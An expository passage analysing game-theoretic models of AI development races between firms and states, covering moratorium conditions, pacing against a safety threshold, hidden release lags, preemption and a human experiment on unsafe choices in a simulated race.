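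Four historical cases illustrate the model. In the 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration in a close race, and the Americans launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its rivals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states is wide and public, and most states that could build a bomb have not tried.

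One case for each combination of gap and publicity is weak evidence, especially since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the model. The American missile programme also fits the model poorly. The model assumes that a state has correct beliefs about the odds even when it doesn't know its rival's strength, but American estimates were badly wrong. Most of the cases show how fast states built but include little about how many precautions they dropped.

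The Manhattan Project is a better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. American spending then rose steeply, and officials went ahead with the first test although some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States was also at war by 1942, which would have raised spending and secrecy whatever scientists believed about uranium.

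### More competitors and a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new team brings its own talent and takes nothing from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers *fragmentation*, in which more firms divide the same pool of chips and engineers. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes doom.

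A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose $n$ equal firms share one pool, and each spends a fraction $a$ of its part on speed. Its chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, its AGI is safe with probability $1-a$ and worth 1, and otherwise every firm gets nothing. In equilibrium each firm chooses

$$a=\frac{n-1}{2n-1}.$$

Two firms together use a third of the pool for speed, three use 40 percent and five use 44 percent. Going from two firms to five therefore makes the industry a third faster and raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 44 percent, with the same number of chips. A forecaster who extrapolates only the total supply of chips would miss both changes.

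Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The same situation arises in the stag hunt, where two racing states get −3 each but one that stops alone gets −6, because it still bears the risk and has given up the prize. UChicago Harris (2026), in an account of the research, suggests that this may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development, since a common rule would free them from a race they would rather not run. But these executives may also believe that their own firm is the safest.

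Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner in this model. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms have enough for both speed and precautions, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on chips would therefore delay AGI in the model, but a forecaster needs to know how many firms are competing to say whether it would reduce the risk. Gan, whose model does not assume a fixed pool, likewise finds that adding laboratories raises total risk in his calibrated cases, even where it makes each laboratory slow down.

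Safety agreements also get harder with more members. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) studies an agreement that works only if enough members comply. Suppose three of five laboratories must comply, and complying lowers a laboratory's payoff by 0.1. If fewer than three comply, every laboratory has a 50 percent chance of losing 1. A laboratory that expects exactly two others to comply does better by complying, because it gives up 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. In any other case its compliance doesn't change the risk, so it does better by not complying. It is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to comply, and also for exactly three to comply while the other two benefit without complying.

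LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of AI researchers who sometimes copy one another's behaviour, usually that of the more successful. They find that cooperation does best in small groups where compliance requires little sacrifice and people think failure is likely to do serious harm. The players decide whether to follow ethics guidelines, so the results probably apply more to professional norms than to a race between states.

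According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), first-mover advantages can make competing firms deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks, often argue that each state would do better to race whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this argument by combining the choice between two options with a logistic contest function. Each of two states either pauses, which means complete safety ($s=1$), or races with a 15 percent risk of disaster ($s=0.85$). A state that races against a pausing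 rival gains $1-s$ in the contest. If $\Delta$ is a state's lead and $\sigma$ is uncertainty about the technology, its chance of winning against a pausing rival is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}\ \text{if it pauses, and}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+1-s)/\sigma}}\ \text{if it races.}$$

For two equal states and $\sigma=0.15$, racing raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.73. With a $\sigma$ of 0.10 it would be 0.82, and with 0.20 it would be 0.68. (The parameter $\sigma$ is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness.)

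A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and a disaster is worth $-K$ to both states. If two equal states both pause, each expects 0.5. If one races alone, it expects $0.73\,(0.85-0.15K)$, which is less than 0.5 once $K$ exceeds about 1.1. A mutual pause is therefore stable if the gap between defeat and disaster is at least about 1.1 times the gap between victory and defeat. A government that fears extinction would easily meet this condition, but one that thinks of a disaster as a damaging accident would not.

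Stability is not enough, because at that point a mutual race is stable too. When both race, the risk of disaster is 15 percent, and if one of them pauses it falls only to 11 percent, because the racer will probably win. Pausing against a racing rival therefore pays only when $K$ exceeds 3.9. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following outcomes for different values of $K$:

| States | Both race | In between | Both pause |
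|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $K$ below 1.1 | 1.1 to 3.9: both pause or both race | $K$ above 3.9 |
| One ahead by 0.15 | $K$ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 2.1: only the frontrunner pauses | $K$ above 2.1 |

In the second row, a racing laggard draws level with a pausing frontrunner. The frontrunner may accept this because it still has an even chance of winning and avoids causing a disaster itself. When $K$ is above 2.1, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. A clear lead makes a moratorium harder to sustain when $K$ is between 1.1 and 2.1, but makes trust unnecessary when $K$ is between 2.1 and 3.9.

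A pause is also easier to achieve when victory is less valuable. If the loser still gets 0.3, equal states can sustain a pause when $K$ is above about 0.5, and they no longer need trust to do so when $K$ is above 2.4.

These thresholds depend on a generous definition of pausing. A state that pauses in the model can still win the race, and if both pause, one of them gets superintelligence with no risk. Pausing in this sense is closer to perfectly careful development than to a ban. While a real ban lasted, neither state would win anything, so a government that expects large benefits from superintelligence would have less reason to accept one. The 15 percent figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

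The paper argues that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, and that self-interest may therefore favour a moratorium sooner than most people assume. It cites open letters, polls in which most Americans see AI as a threat to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so concern in government can also recede. None of this evidence measures $K$, which is how much worse a government thinks a disaster would be than defeat by its main rival. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Its algebra is easy to check, though, and refutes the claim that racing must be in every state's interest.

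## Races over time and the conditions for slowing down

Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, and found that a mutual pause and a mutual race can both be stable. Real laboratories can change their choices over time. One might start carefully and speed up after a rival pulls ahead, or stop and wait for its rival. When players respond to each other's progress, the gap between them affects how hard each one works. A laboratory considering a slowdown also has to anticipate what its rival will do next.

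### When the laggard gives up

Some models of races over time include no danger. In the memoryless race, no firm can get ahead. Suppose instead that a firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience, and that the prize is large enough to repay one firm's research but not two firms'. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a firm that starts a day early can then drive its rival out, which economists call *preemption*. If both kept working, the early firm would be the first to reach the point where it expects to profit from continuing even if its rival never quits. From then on, the rival would expect to lose money by staying. It foresees this and drops out at the beginning, although it might have won by luck.

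A laggard has a reason to stay in the race if it can *leapfrog* the leader. This can happen when research has two stages, because a lucky laggard may finish the first stage before the leader does. The former leader may then give up. Leapfrogging can also happen when firms see each other's work only after a delay.

In an invented example that uses Fudenberg and colleagues' model of such a delay, two laboratories compete for a prize of 20. In each period, a laboratory can do nothing, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 3. Neither laboratory sees the other's choice until the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they toss a coin if they are level.

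If two laboratories are level with four steps to go, both take two steps per period and finish after two periods. If one is two steps behind, it drops out, because the leader would notice it catching up before it drew level. The leader then takes single steps, which are cheaper, and finishes after four periods.

When the gap is one step, both laboratories must be unpredictable. Suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard two. If the leader were sure to take one step, the laggard would take two and draw level. If the leader were sure to take two, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have wasted money by hurrying. In equilibrium, the leader hurries with probability 0.7 and the laggard quits with probability 0.8.

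In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. This agrees with what Grossman and Shapiro found for two-stage races. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

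A forecaster who measures the pace of progress while two laboratories are level may therefore overestimate progress after one pulls ahead. In the example, a gap of two steps doubles the time to the finish, and a larger prize would not change that. But the laggard quits only because second place earns nothing, whereas an AI laboratory that can still sell a slightly weaker model has a reason to continue.

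### Strategies that depend on the state

In these races, each laboratory decides what to do based on the current *state*, meaning the present facts that affect future payoffs, such as each laboratory's capability. A *Markov strategy* is a plan that bases a player's choices only on the state. A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a set of Markov strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' from every possible state.

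The bakers' informal agreement to bring 3 trays each was not an equilibrium of this kind, because Ruth would have punished Tom for last week's extra trays even though they had no effect on this week's customers. Ruling out such punishments leaves fewer equilibria and lets a forecaster work from the laboratories' current positions without knowing their history. But she may miss some kinds of cooperation, so a model is worth solving both with and without such punishments.

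### A race against a safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The *frontier* is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate $g$ between 0 and 1.

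While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would end all their profits. The hazard never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety has caught up. Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2},$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two capabilities and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Fudenberg and Koh's main example has $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ and a discount rate of $r=3$. If firm 1 alone advances by 0.1, its profit rises by 22 percent and its rival's falls by about 10 percent. If both advance by 0.1, both profits rise by about 11 percent.

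They compare two sets of strategies. In the *racing profile*, both firms always develop at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, if both firms are at the threshold, they advance at speed $g$ and stay on it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader either waits or keeps racing, whichever gives the leader the higher payoff.

### Three regions

To see which profile is an equilibrium, we compare what a firm expects to earn per unit of its current profit. If both firms start level at the threshold and pace, there is no danger and profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$. Each firm's payoff is

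$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}=\frac{1}{3-0.5}=0.4.$$

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard increases as they leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rising hazard by the *effective hazard* $\lambda$, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable. The payoff from racing is then

$$R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}=\frac{1}{2+\lambda}.$$

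Either firm can secure at least $R$ by racing, whatever its rival does. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its rival's slowness can only increase its profits. Lasting joint pacing is therefore impossible if $R$ is larger than $P$, which is the case when

$$\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)=0.5.$$

This argument also applies to strategies that depend on the past, so no threat or promise can sustain permanent joint pacing below that level.

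The second cutoff tells us when racing stops being an equilibrium. Suppose a firm leads, its capability is exactly at the threshold, and its rival always races. By pacing, the leader avoids all danger for as long as it remains ahead. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate $g\alpha$, and the rival's progress lowers it at the rate $\beta$. If the rival never caught up, the leader would earn

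$$\frac{1}{r+\beta-g\alpha}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

When $R$ is below this value, the leader gains by pacing for a while before it resumes racing, even though the rival never slows down. This happens when

$$\lambda>(1-g)\alpha=1.$$

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races (if it never caught up) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
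| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

At exactly 0.5 and 1, both profiles are equilibria. Between these cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, yet they can get stuck in a race. The frontier advances at speed 1 if they race and 0.5 if they pace, even though the technology, profits and danger are the same. A forecaster who knew every number in the model would still have two possible curves for the frontier, and would need evidence about what the firms expect of each other to choose between them.

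### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm is at the threshold and leads by 0.1. If the leader paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. With these numbers, the leader's profit stays constant until then because its progress offsets the rival's.

The profit from this interval is worth 0.150. After discounting, whatever follows counts for 0.549 of its value. If the rival keeps racing after it has caught up, the former leader has to race too, and its total payoff is

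$$0.150+0.549\times 0.3448=0.3396.$$

Racing from the start would have given the leader 0.3448, which is more than it gets by slowing down alone. If both firms pace after the rival has caught up, the same slowdown gives the leader $0.150+0.549\times 0.4=0.370$, so it does better by slowing down. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do once they are level.

Racing is an equilibrium in this example, even though it is very dangerous. The hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold. If two firms race from the threshold, there is a 50% chance of a disaster within about 0.66 units of time, and a disaster is certain eventually.

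A longer lead makes waiting less attractive, because the leader gives up more by letting its rival catch up. In the example, a leader at the threshold with a lead of more than about 0.29 does better by continuing to race, even if its rival would pace after catching up. Above the second cutoff, a leader at the threshold waits no matter how large its lead is.

It may also become too late for firms to pause. Under the pacing profile, two level firms that are already above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short enough. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the limit in this example is about 0.65 above the threshold, or a pause of 1.3 units of time. Beyond that limit both firms race, because pausing would hold back their growth and leave them in danger for too long.

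Faster safety research favours pacing. If $g$ were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the frontier would pull away more slowly in a race and the effective hazard would fall from 0.9 to about 0.45. But the second cutoff would fall further, from 1 to 0.4, because firms have less reason to race when they can grow almost as fast without danger. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium. Greater patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers later in the race.

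Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given and assume that both firms know where the threshold is. Their model leaves out the possibility that laboratories could spend more on safety in order to go faster. Laboratories can also disagree about how safe their systems are. If one firm believed the threshold was higher than its rival did, it might think it was pacing while the rival thought a race was starting.

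### Threats and hidden models

Firms that remember the past can sustain pacing with a *grim trigger*, under which both pace until either speeds up, and then both race forever. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, a firm gets 0.4 by continuing to pace and 0.345 by speeding up and starting a race, so it continues to pace.

The threat is credible because a race is an equilibrium, so neither firm has a reason to stop once it has begun. Fudenberg and Koh prove the result for a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff. Permanent joint pacing is then possible exactly when each firm prefers it to a race at every level of capability they would reach. With the profits in their main model, this condition gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5.

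Patient firms can sometimes profit more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm accepts some danger in return for its own turn, so the most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest.

The analysis so far assumes that a firm can respond at once, but laboratories develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag $L$ between development and release, and assume that a model creates no profit and no danger until its release. If a firm secretly races, its rival finds out when the first improved model comes out. The rival then starts racing too, but needs another $L$ to release its own improved models. By then the cheating firm has a lasting lead of $(1-g)L$.

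With a hazard of 0.9, the payoff from cheating, counted from the first release that it affects, is

$$\frac{1-e^{-2.4L}}{2.4}+\frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9}.$$

The first term is the profit earned before the rival can respond, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. With no lag, the formula gives the 0.345 that the grim trigger allows. The payoff rises with $L$ and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at $L=0.61$. With a longer lag, no equilibrium sustains joint pacing. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

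| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

These lags are in the model's units of time and are not estimates for AI. If a unit were a year, a lag of 0.61 would be about seven months, but a discount rate of 3 would mean that firms valued next year's money at only 5 percent of today's. If the discount rate were 1.5 instead, pacing at a hazard of 0.9 would hold with a lag of up to 1.41. The amount of secrecy under which an agreement can hold depends heavily on how patient the firms are.

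A firm can benefit from making its own internal progress visible, because its rival then has less to fear from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in each firm, such as the research organisation METR, could provide this visibility. They probably understate the problem, because if a firm uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, its hidden lead will grow faster than $(1-g)L$.

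It is less certain that visibility always helps. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the hazard first reaches the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further while the firms are level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In one numerical example, the frontier ends up between about 1.9 and 3.5 in every equilibrium.

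If firms take a long time to notice that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped first would lose ground and remain in danger until its rival noticed.

In the paper's next case, each firm also fears that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so each waits for the other. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

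### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in his model of preemption. Two players can each deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. It costs the leader $I$ and causes a disaster with probability $p$, in which case both players lose $D$. Otherwise AGI is worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{leader: }(1-S)(1-p)V-pD-I,\qquad \text{follower: }S(1-p)V-pD.$$

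Tan assumes that a player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. Since $pD$ cancels, that happens once the prize exceeds

$$V=\frac{I}{(1-2S)(1-p)}.$$

With invented values of $I=10$, $p=0.2$, $D=200$ and $S=0$, this threshold is 12.5. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Between 12.5 and 62.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If $D$ doubles to 400, the top of the region rises to 112.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5.

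If a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, the cancellation disappears, but the race gets worse. Suppose a laboratory believes that its own AGI would cause a disaster with probability 0.2 and its rival's with probability 0.25. If the rival deploys first, the laboratory's expected loss is 50. If the laboratory deploys first, its expected damage of 40 and its investment of 10 also add up to 50, but it has a chance of winning the prize. It therefore deploys for any positive prize, and a larger $D$ would give it more reason to hurry.

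Tan's two remedies are large. For the players to wait until deployment is good for both of them together, the follower would have to receive 44 percent of the prize in this example. Alternatively, the deploying laboratory would have to pay $2D$, or 400. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral of twice the cost of global ruin. But in his formula the laboratory pays only if a disaster happens, while in his text it loses the collateral for any deployment without a safety certificate. If the payment were certain, 80 would be enough in this example. A laboratory might be able to post that much if the disaster were one the world could survive.

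### Why the models disagree

Both analyses have two players who share the damage from a disaster. They differ in what the players can do and what they can expect of each other:

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's choice | When to deploy, once and for all | How fast to develop, revised at any time |
| What happens if one player holds back | The rival deploys | The rival may hold back too |
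| Source of danger | The first deployment | The frontier's distance above the safety threshold |
| Second place | Worth almost nothing | Still profitable |

The conclusions differ mainly because of different assumptions about how the rival will react. In Tan's example with a prize of 30, a player that deploys first has an expected payoff of −26, and one whose rival deploys first has an expected payoff of −40. If neither deploys, both get at least zero. A player can therefore expect to do better by deploying only if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 65 percent. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate anyway. Without that assumption, the suicide region is a stag hunt, and mutual waiting is also an equilibrium.

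The same cancellation occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm's rival is level with it and will race regardless, the firm cannot lower the frontier by slowing down. It would face the same danger and lose profit, so it races too. With a release lag, joint racing is therefore an equilibrium outcome at every level of danger. A firm can reduce the danger by slowing down alone only if it is strictly ahead, because only a firm in the lead sets the frontier by itself.

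Restraint is also easier to sustain when rivals can respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats gains a small lead before its rival responds. In Tan's model, no response is possible after the first deployment, so a grim trigger can't deter cheating. Forecasters should therefore ask whether AGI will arrive as one decisive event or as a series of improvements that rivals can match.

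The value of second place works differently in the two models. In Tan's model, sharing the prize weakens firms' incentive to go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a rival's progress hurts more as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, which makes pacing easier to sustain. If $\beta$ were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A joint race would then bring the firms very little growth, so even a small danger would make them prefer pacing.

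The models also differ about what a serious but survivable accident would do. Tan expects that people would revise $D$ upwards while the prize stayed the same, so the race would continue unchanged, or speed up if each laboratory trusts itself more than its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard could make pacing possible or end the racing equilibrium. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. That fits his model, but expectations of what AI would be worth probably rose too, and a large enough rise would favour racing in either model. An accident that changed beliefs about the danger but not expected profits would be a better test.

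## Testing the models on past technologies and on people

Forecasters can test parts of these models on the history of earlier technologies and on people who play simplified races, though they can't arrange an accident that changes only beliefs about danger. They need to check separately whether a model predicts a technology's path in data that wasn't used to build the model, whether people make the choices it assumes, and whether it forecasts better than a simpler method, because a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

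### How a hold-out test works

In a *hold-out test*, a forecaster sets aside part of the data, builds her model from the rest, and checks its forecasts against the part she set aside. Suppose she has yearly performance figures for two chip makers from 2005 to 2020 and hides everything after 2016. She first writes down what she will forecast and how she will measure the error, so that she can't later pick a measure that favors her model. She then uses the data up to 2016 to choose the model's players, rules and numbers, solves the model, and records a forecast for each hidden year. She also records forecasts from a plain trend and from the assumption that nothing will change. She looks at the hidden figures only after recording all three sets of forecasts.

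Suppose performance in 2020 turns out to be 240, and the game model forecast 260 while the trend gave 230. The trend's error is half as large as the game model's, so she would have done better without the game, even though an error of 8 percent over four years looks respectable on its own. One year is also very little evidence, so she should repeat the test with other cut-off years. If she adjusts the model after seeing the hidden data, she needs new data to test it again.

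A period with a merger, a new subsidy or an export ban is a better test of a game-theoretic model, because extrapolating a trend predicts well as long as the rules stay the same, as in the example of the bakers' trays.

### Product roadmaps as best responses

Smirnova, Golkar and Vingerhoeds (2018) ran a small test of this kind on a game model in *A game-theoretic framework for concurrent technology roadmap planning using best-response techniques*. A technology roadmap is a company's plan for what to develop and when. In their model, two companies take turns releasing products, and each responds to the other's latest release.

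They plot each company's past releases against its rival's and fit a line, which they treat as the company's best-response function. They take the point where the two lines cross to be the Nash equilibrium. Starting from the companies' current products, they read off one company's response, then the other's response to that, and so on. They compare these responses with the *Pareto frontier*, the set of products that no other product beats on both price and performance, to find designs the companies might choose. Finally, they arrange the designs in a tree of moves and solve it by working backwards from the last move.

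Their example is the market for graphics chips, in which AMD and NVIDIA compete. They forecast NVIDIA's move from 2010 to 2011, measuring performance in billions of calculations per second:

| | Performance | Price |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's starting point, 2010 | 600 | $144.66 |
| Forecast for 2011 | 698.4 and 601.3 | $97.30 and $84.98 |
| Released in 2011 | 311 and 155.5 | $87.44 and $64.26 |

The game's forecasts were too high on performance by factors of 2.2 and 3.9, and too high on price by 11 and 32 percent. Compared with assuming that NVIDIA's next cards would match its starting point, the game had much smaller errors on price but slightly larger ones on performance.

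Even this result is doubtful. Smirnova and colleagues set out to study each company's best cards, but the released cards in the table cost less than 90 dollars, so they were probably cheaper models and a poor match for the forecasts. The forecast also seems to use the actual frontier for 2011, which a forecaster in 2010 could not have known. The two companies released only about 20 top cards between 2010 and 2017, which Smirnova and colleagues consider too few for reliable best-response functions.

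The method also has a problem with technologies that keep improving. Suppose each company's fitted line is 100 plus 0.8 times its rival's performance. Starting from 300, the responses are 340, 372 and 398, approaching 500, where the lines cross. A forecaster who took this literally would expect progress to stop there, although the lines cross at 500 only because of how she fitted them. To forecast continued growth, she would have to let the lines shift over time, and then she would need a theory of what shifts them.

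Such a line also probably doesn't show how one company responds to another. Smirnova, Golkar and Vingerhoeds (2018), in *Competition-driven figures of merit in technology roadmap planning*, use data on two unnamed car makers to look for the product characteristics on which competition is strongest. They interpret a high correlation between the two firms' figures as a sign of strong competition. The correlation is 0.90 for fuel consumption, 0.85 for engine power, 0.82 for price and 0.53 for engine displacement. However, their regressions imply only about 0.80 for fuel consumption, so the order of the first three is uncertain.

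But two firms that ignored each other would also show a nearly perfect correlation if each added three horsepower a year. Car makers' shared suppliers and emissions rules could also produce a correlation. A more informative test would check whether an unusually large improvement by one firm tends to precede one by the other. The car study makes no forecasts, so it doesn't test whether best responses would have predicted later cars. It does offer a possible reason for the mixed result on graphics chips, since Smirnova and colleagues say that the two chip makers' prices depend on each other more than their chips' performance does.

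### A forecast without players

Technologies can affect one another even if nobody in the model makes a choice. Zhang, McAdams and colleagues, in *Technology Evolution Prediction Using Lotka–Volterra Equations*, borrow equations that the mathematician Vito Volterra used for sharks and the fish they eat. If $N$ and $M$ are the performance of two technologies, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=a_nN-b_nN^2+c_{nm}NM,\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=a_mM-b_mM^2+c_{mn}MN.$$

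The first term in each equation is the growth a technology would have by itself, which depends on things like research spending. The second represents technical difficulty, which slows growth as performance rises. The third is the effect of the other technology. With only the first term, performance grows exponentially. Adding the second makes it level off, following an S-shaped curve called the *logistic* curve.

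Zhang, McAdams and colleagues apply the equations to passenger aircraft and their engines from 1960 to 2010. They measure an aircraft by its passenger capacity times its speed times its range, and an engine by its take-off thrust. For the hold-out test, they fit three models to data up to 1998 and forecast 2005, the year in which they place the arrival of the Airbus A380:

| Model | Share of variation explained, 1960–2010 | Error for 2005 |
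|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | 97% | 5% |
| Logistic curve | 94% | 22% |
| Exponential curve | 73% | 122% |

This is a better test than the one on graphics chips because it includes simpler forecasts for comparison. But the errors are for only one year and one aircraft, and the Lotka–Volterra model has eight adjustable numbers, several more than either of the others. The logistic curve had been flat since about 1985, so its 22 percent error is roughly what a forecast of no further change would have produced.

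In the fitted model, aircraft have practically no effect on engines, whose thrust grows by about 3.5 percent a year. Aircraft performance then follows engine thrust. Zhang, McAdams and colleagues forecast that by 2040 aircraft will perform about 2.15 times as well as the A380, and their equations imply that engines will then have about 3.6 times the highest thrust in their data. Their forecast for aircraft therefore depends on extending an exponential trend for engines, with the usual risks of extrapolation.

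A forecaster can't use these equations to predict the effects of a merger between two engine makers, because the equations don't include engine makers. But they are a useful benchmark for game models. If a game model forecasts an aircraft less accurately than the equations do, its extra assumptions need some other justification, for instance that it can predict the effects of the merger.

### Pairs of people in an AI race

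Data on past products rarely show what each firm knew or wanted. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs and can see whether people respond to them as a model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review earlier contest experiments, in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. They describe the direct evidence on races in which risk builds up as limited, but cite a repeated patent-race experiment that Daniel Zizzo published in 2002.

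In one experiment, two people play companies that are developing a technology. In each round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earns a player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the players don't know which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, and if they tie, they split the points.

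Unsafe choices carry a private risk. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round has a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all their points, depending on the version of the game. Choosing Unsafe in half the rounds halves that chance. Players who tie face the same risk, but losers do not.

We can work out what a player should do against a rival who always chooses Safe. In a race of nine rounds, which is the average length under these rules, the expected points are:

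| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Choosing Unsafe once turns a tie into a win and adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. So even at the highest risk, a player has a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once, but a much weaker reason to choose it every time.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through an online platform and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Before collecting data, they registered their predictions that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that people who like risk in general would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. The 60 and 90 percent versions differed by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and scores on a separate test of attitudes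 to risk did not predict people's choices.

They added the 10 percent version later. People chose Unsafe more often in it than in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. This effect is small to moderate and only just statistically significant by the usual standard in the main sample.

The other findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. The strongest is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression that also accounts for the gap between the players, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of Unsafe from 50 to about 70 percent. In another regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical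 significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be due to differences between pairs.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Its size depends on what both players did in the previous round. From the coefficients of the fullest regression, we can calculate how being one step further behind changes the odds of choosing Unsafe:

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Odds of Unsafe, per step behind |
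|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | × 1.34 |
| Safe | Unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | × 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | × 0.81 |

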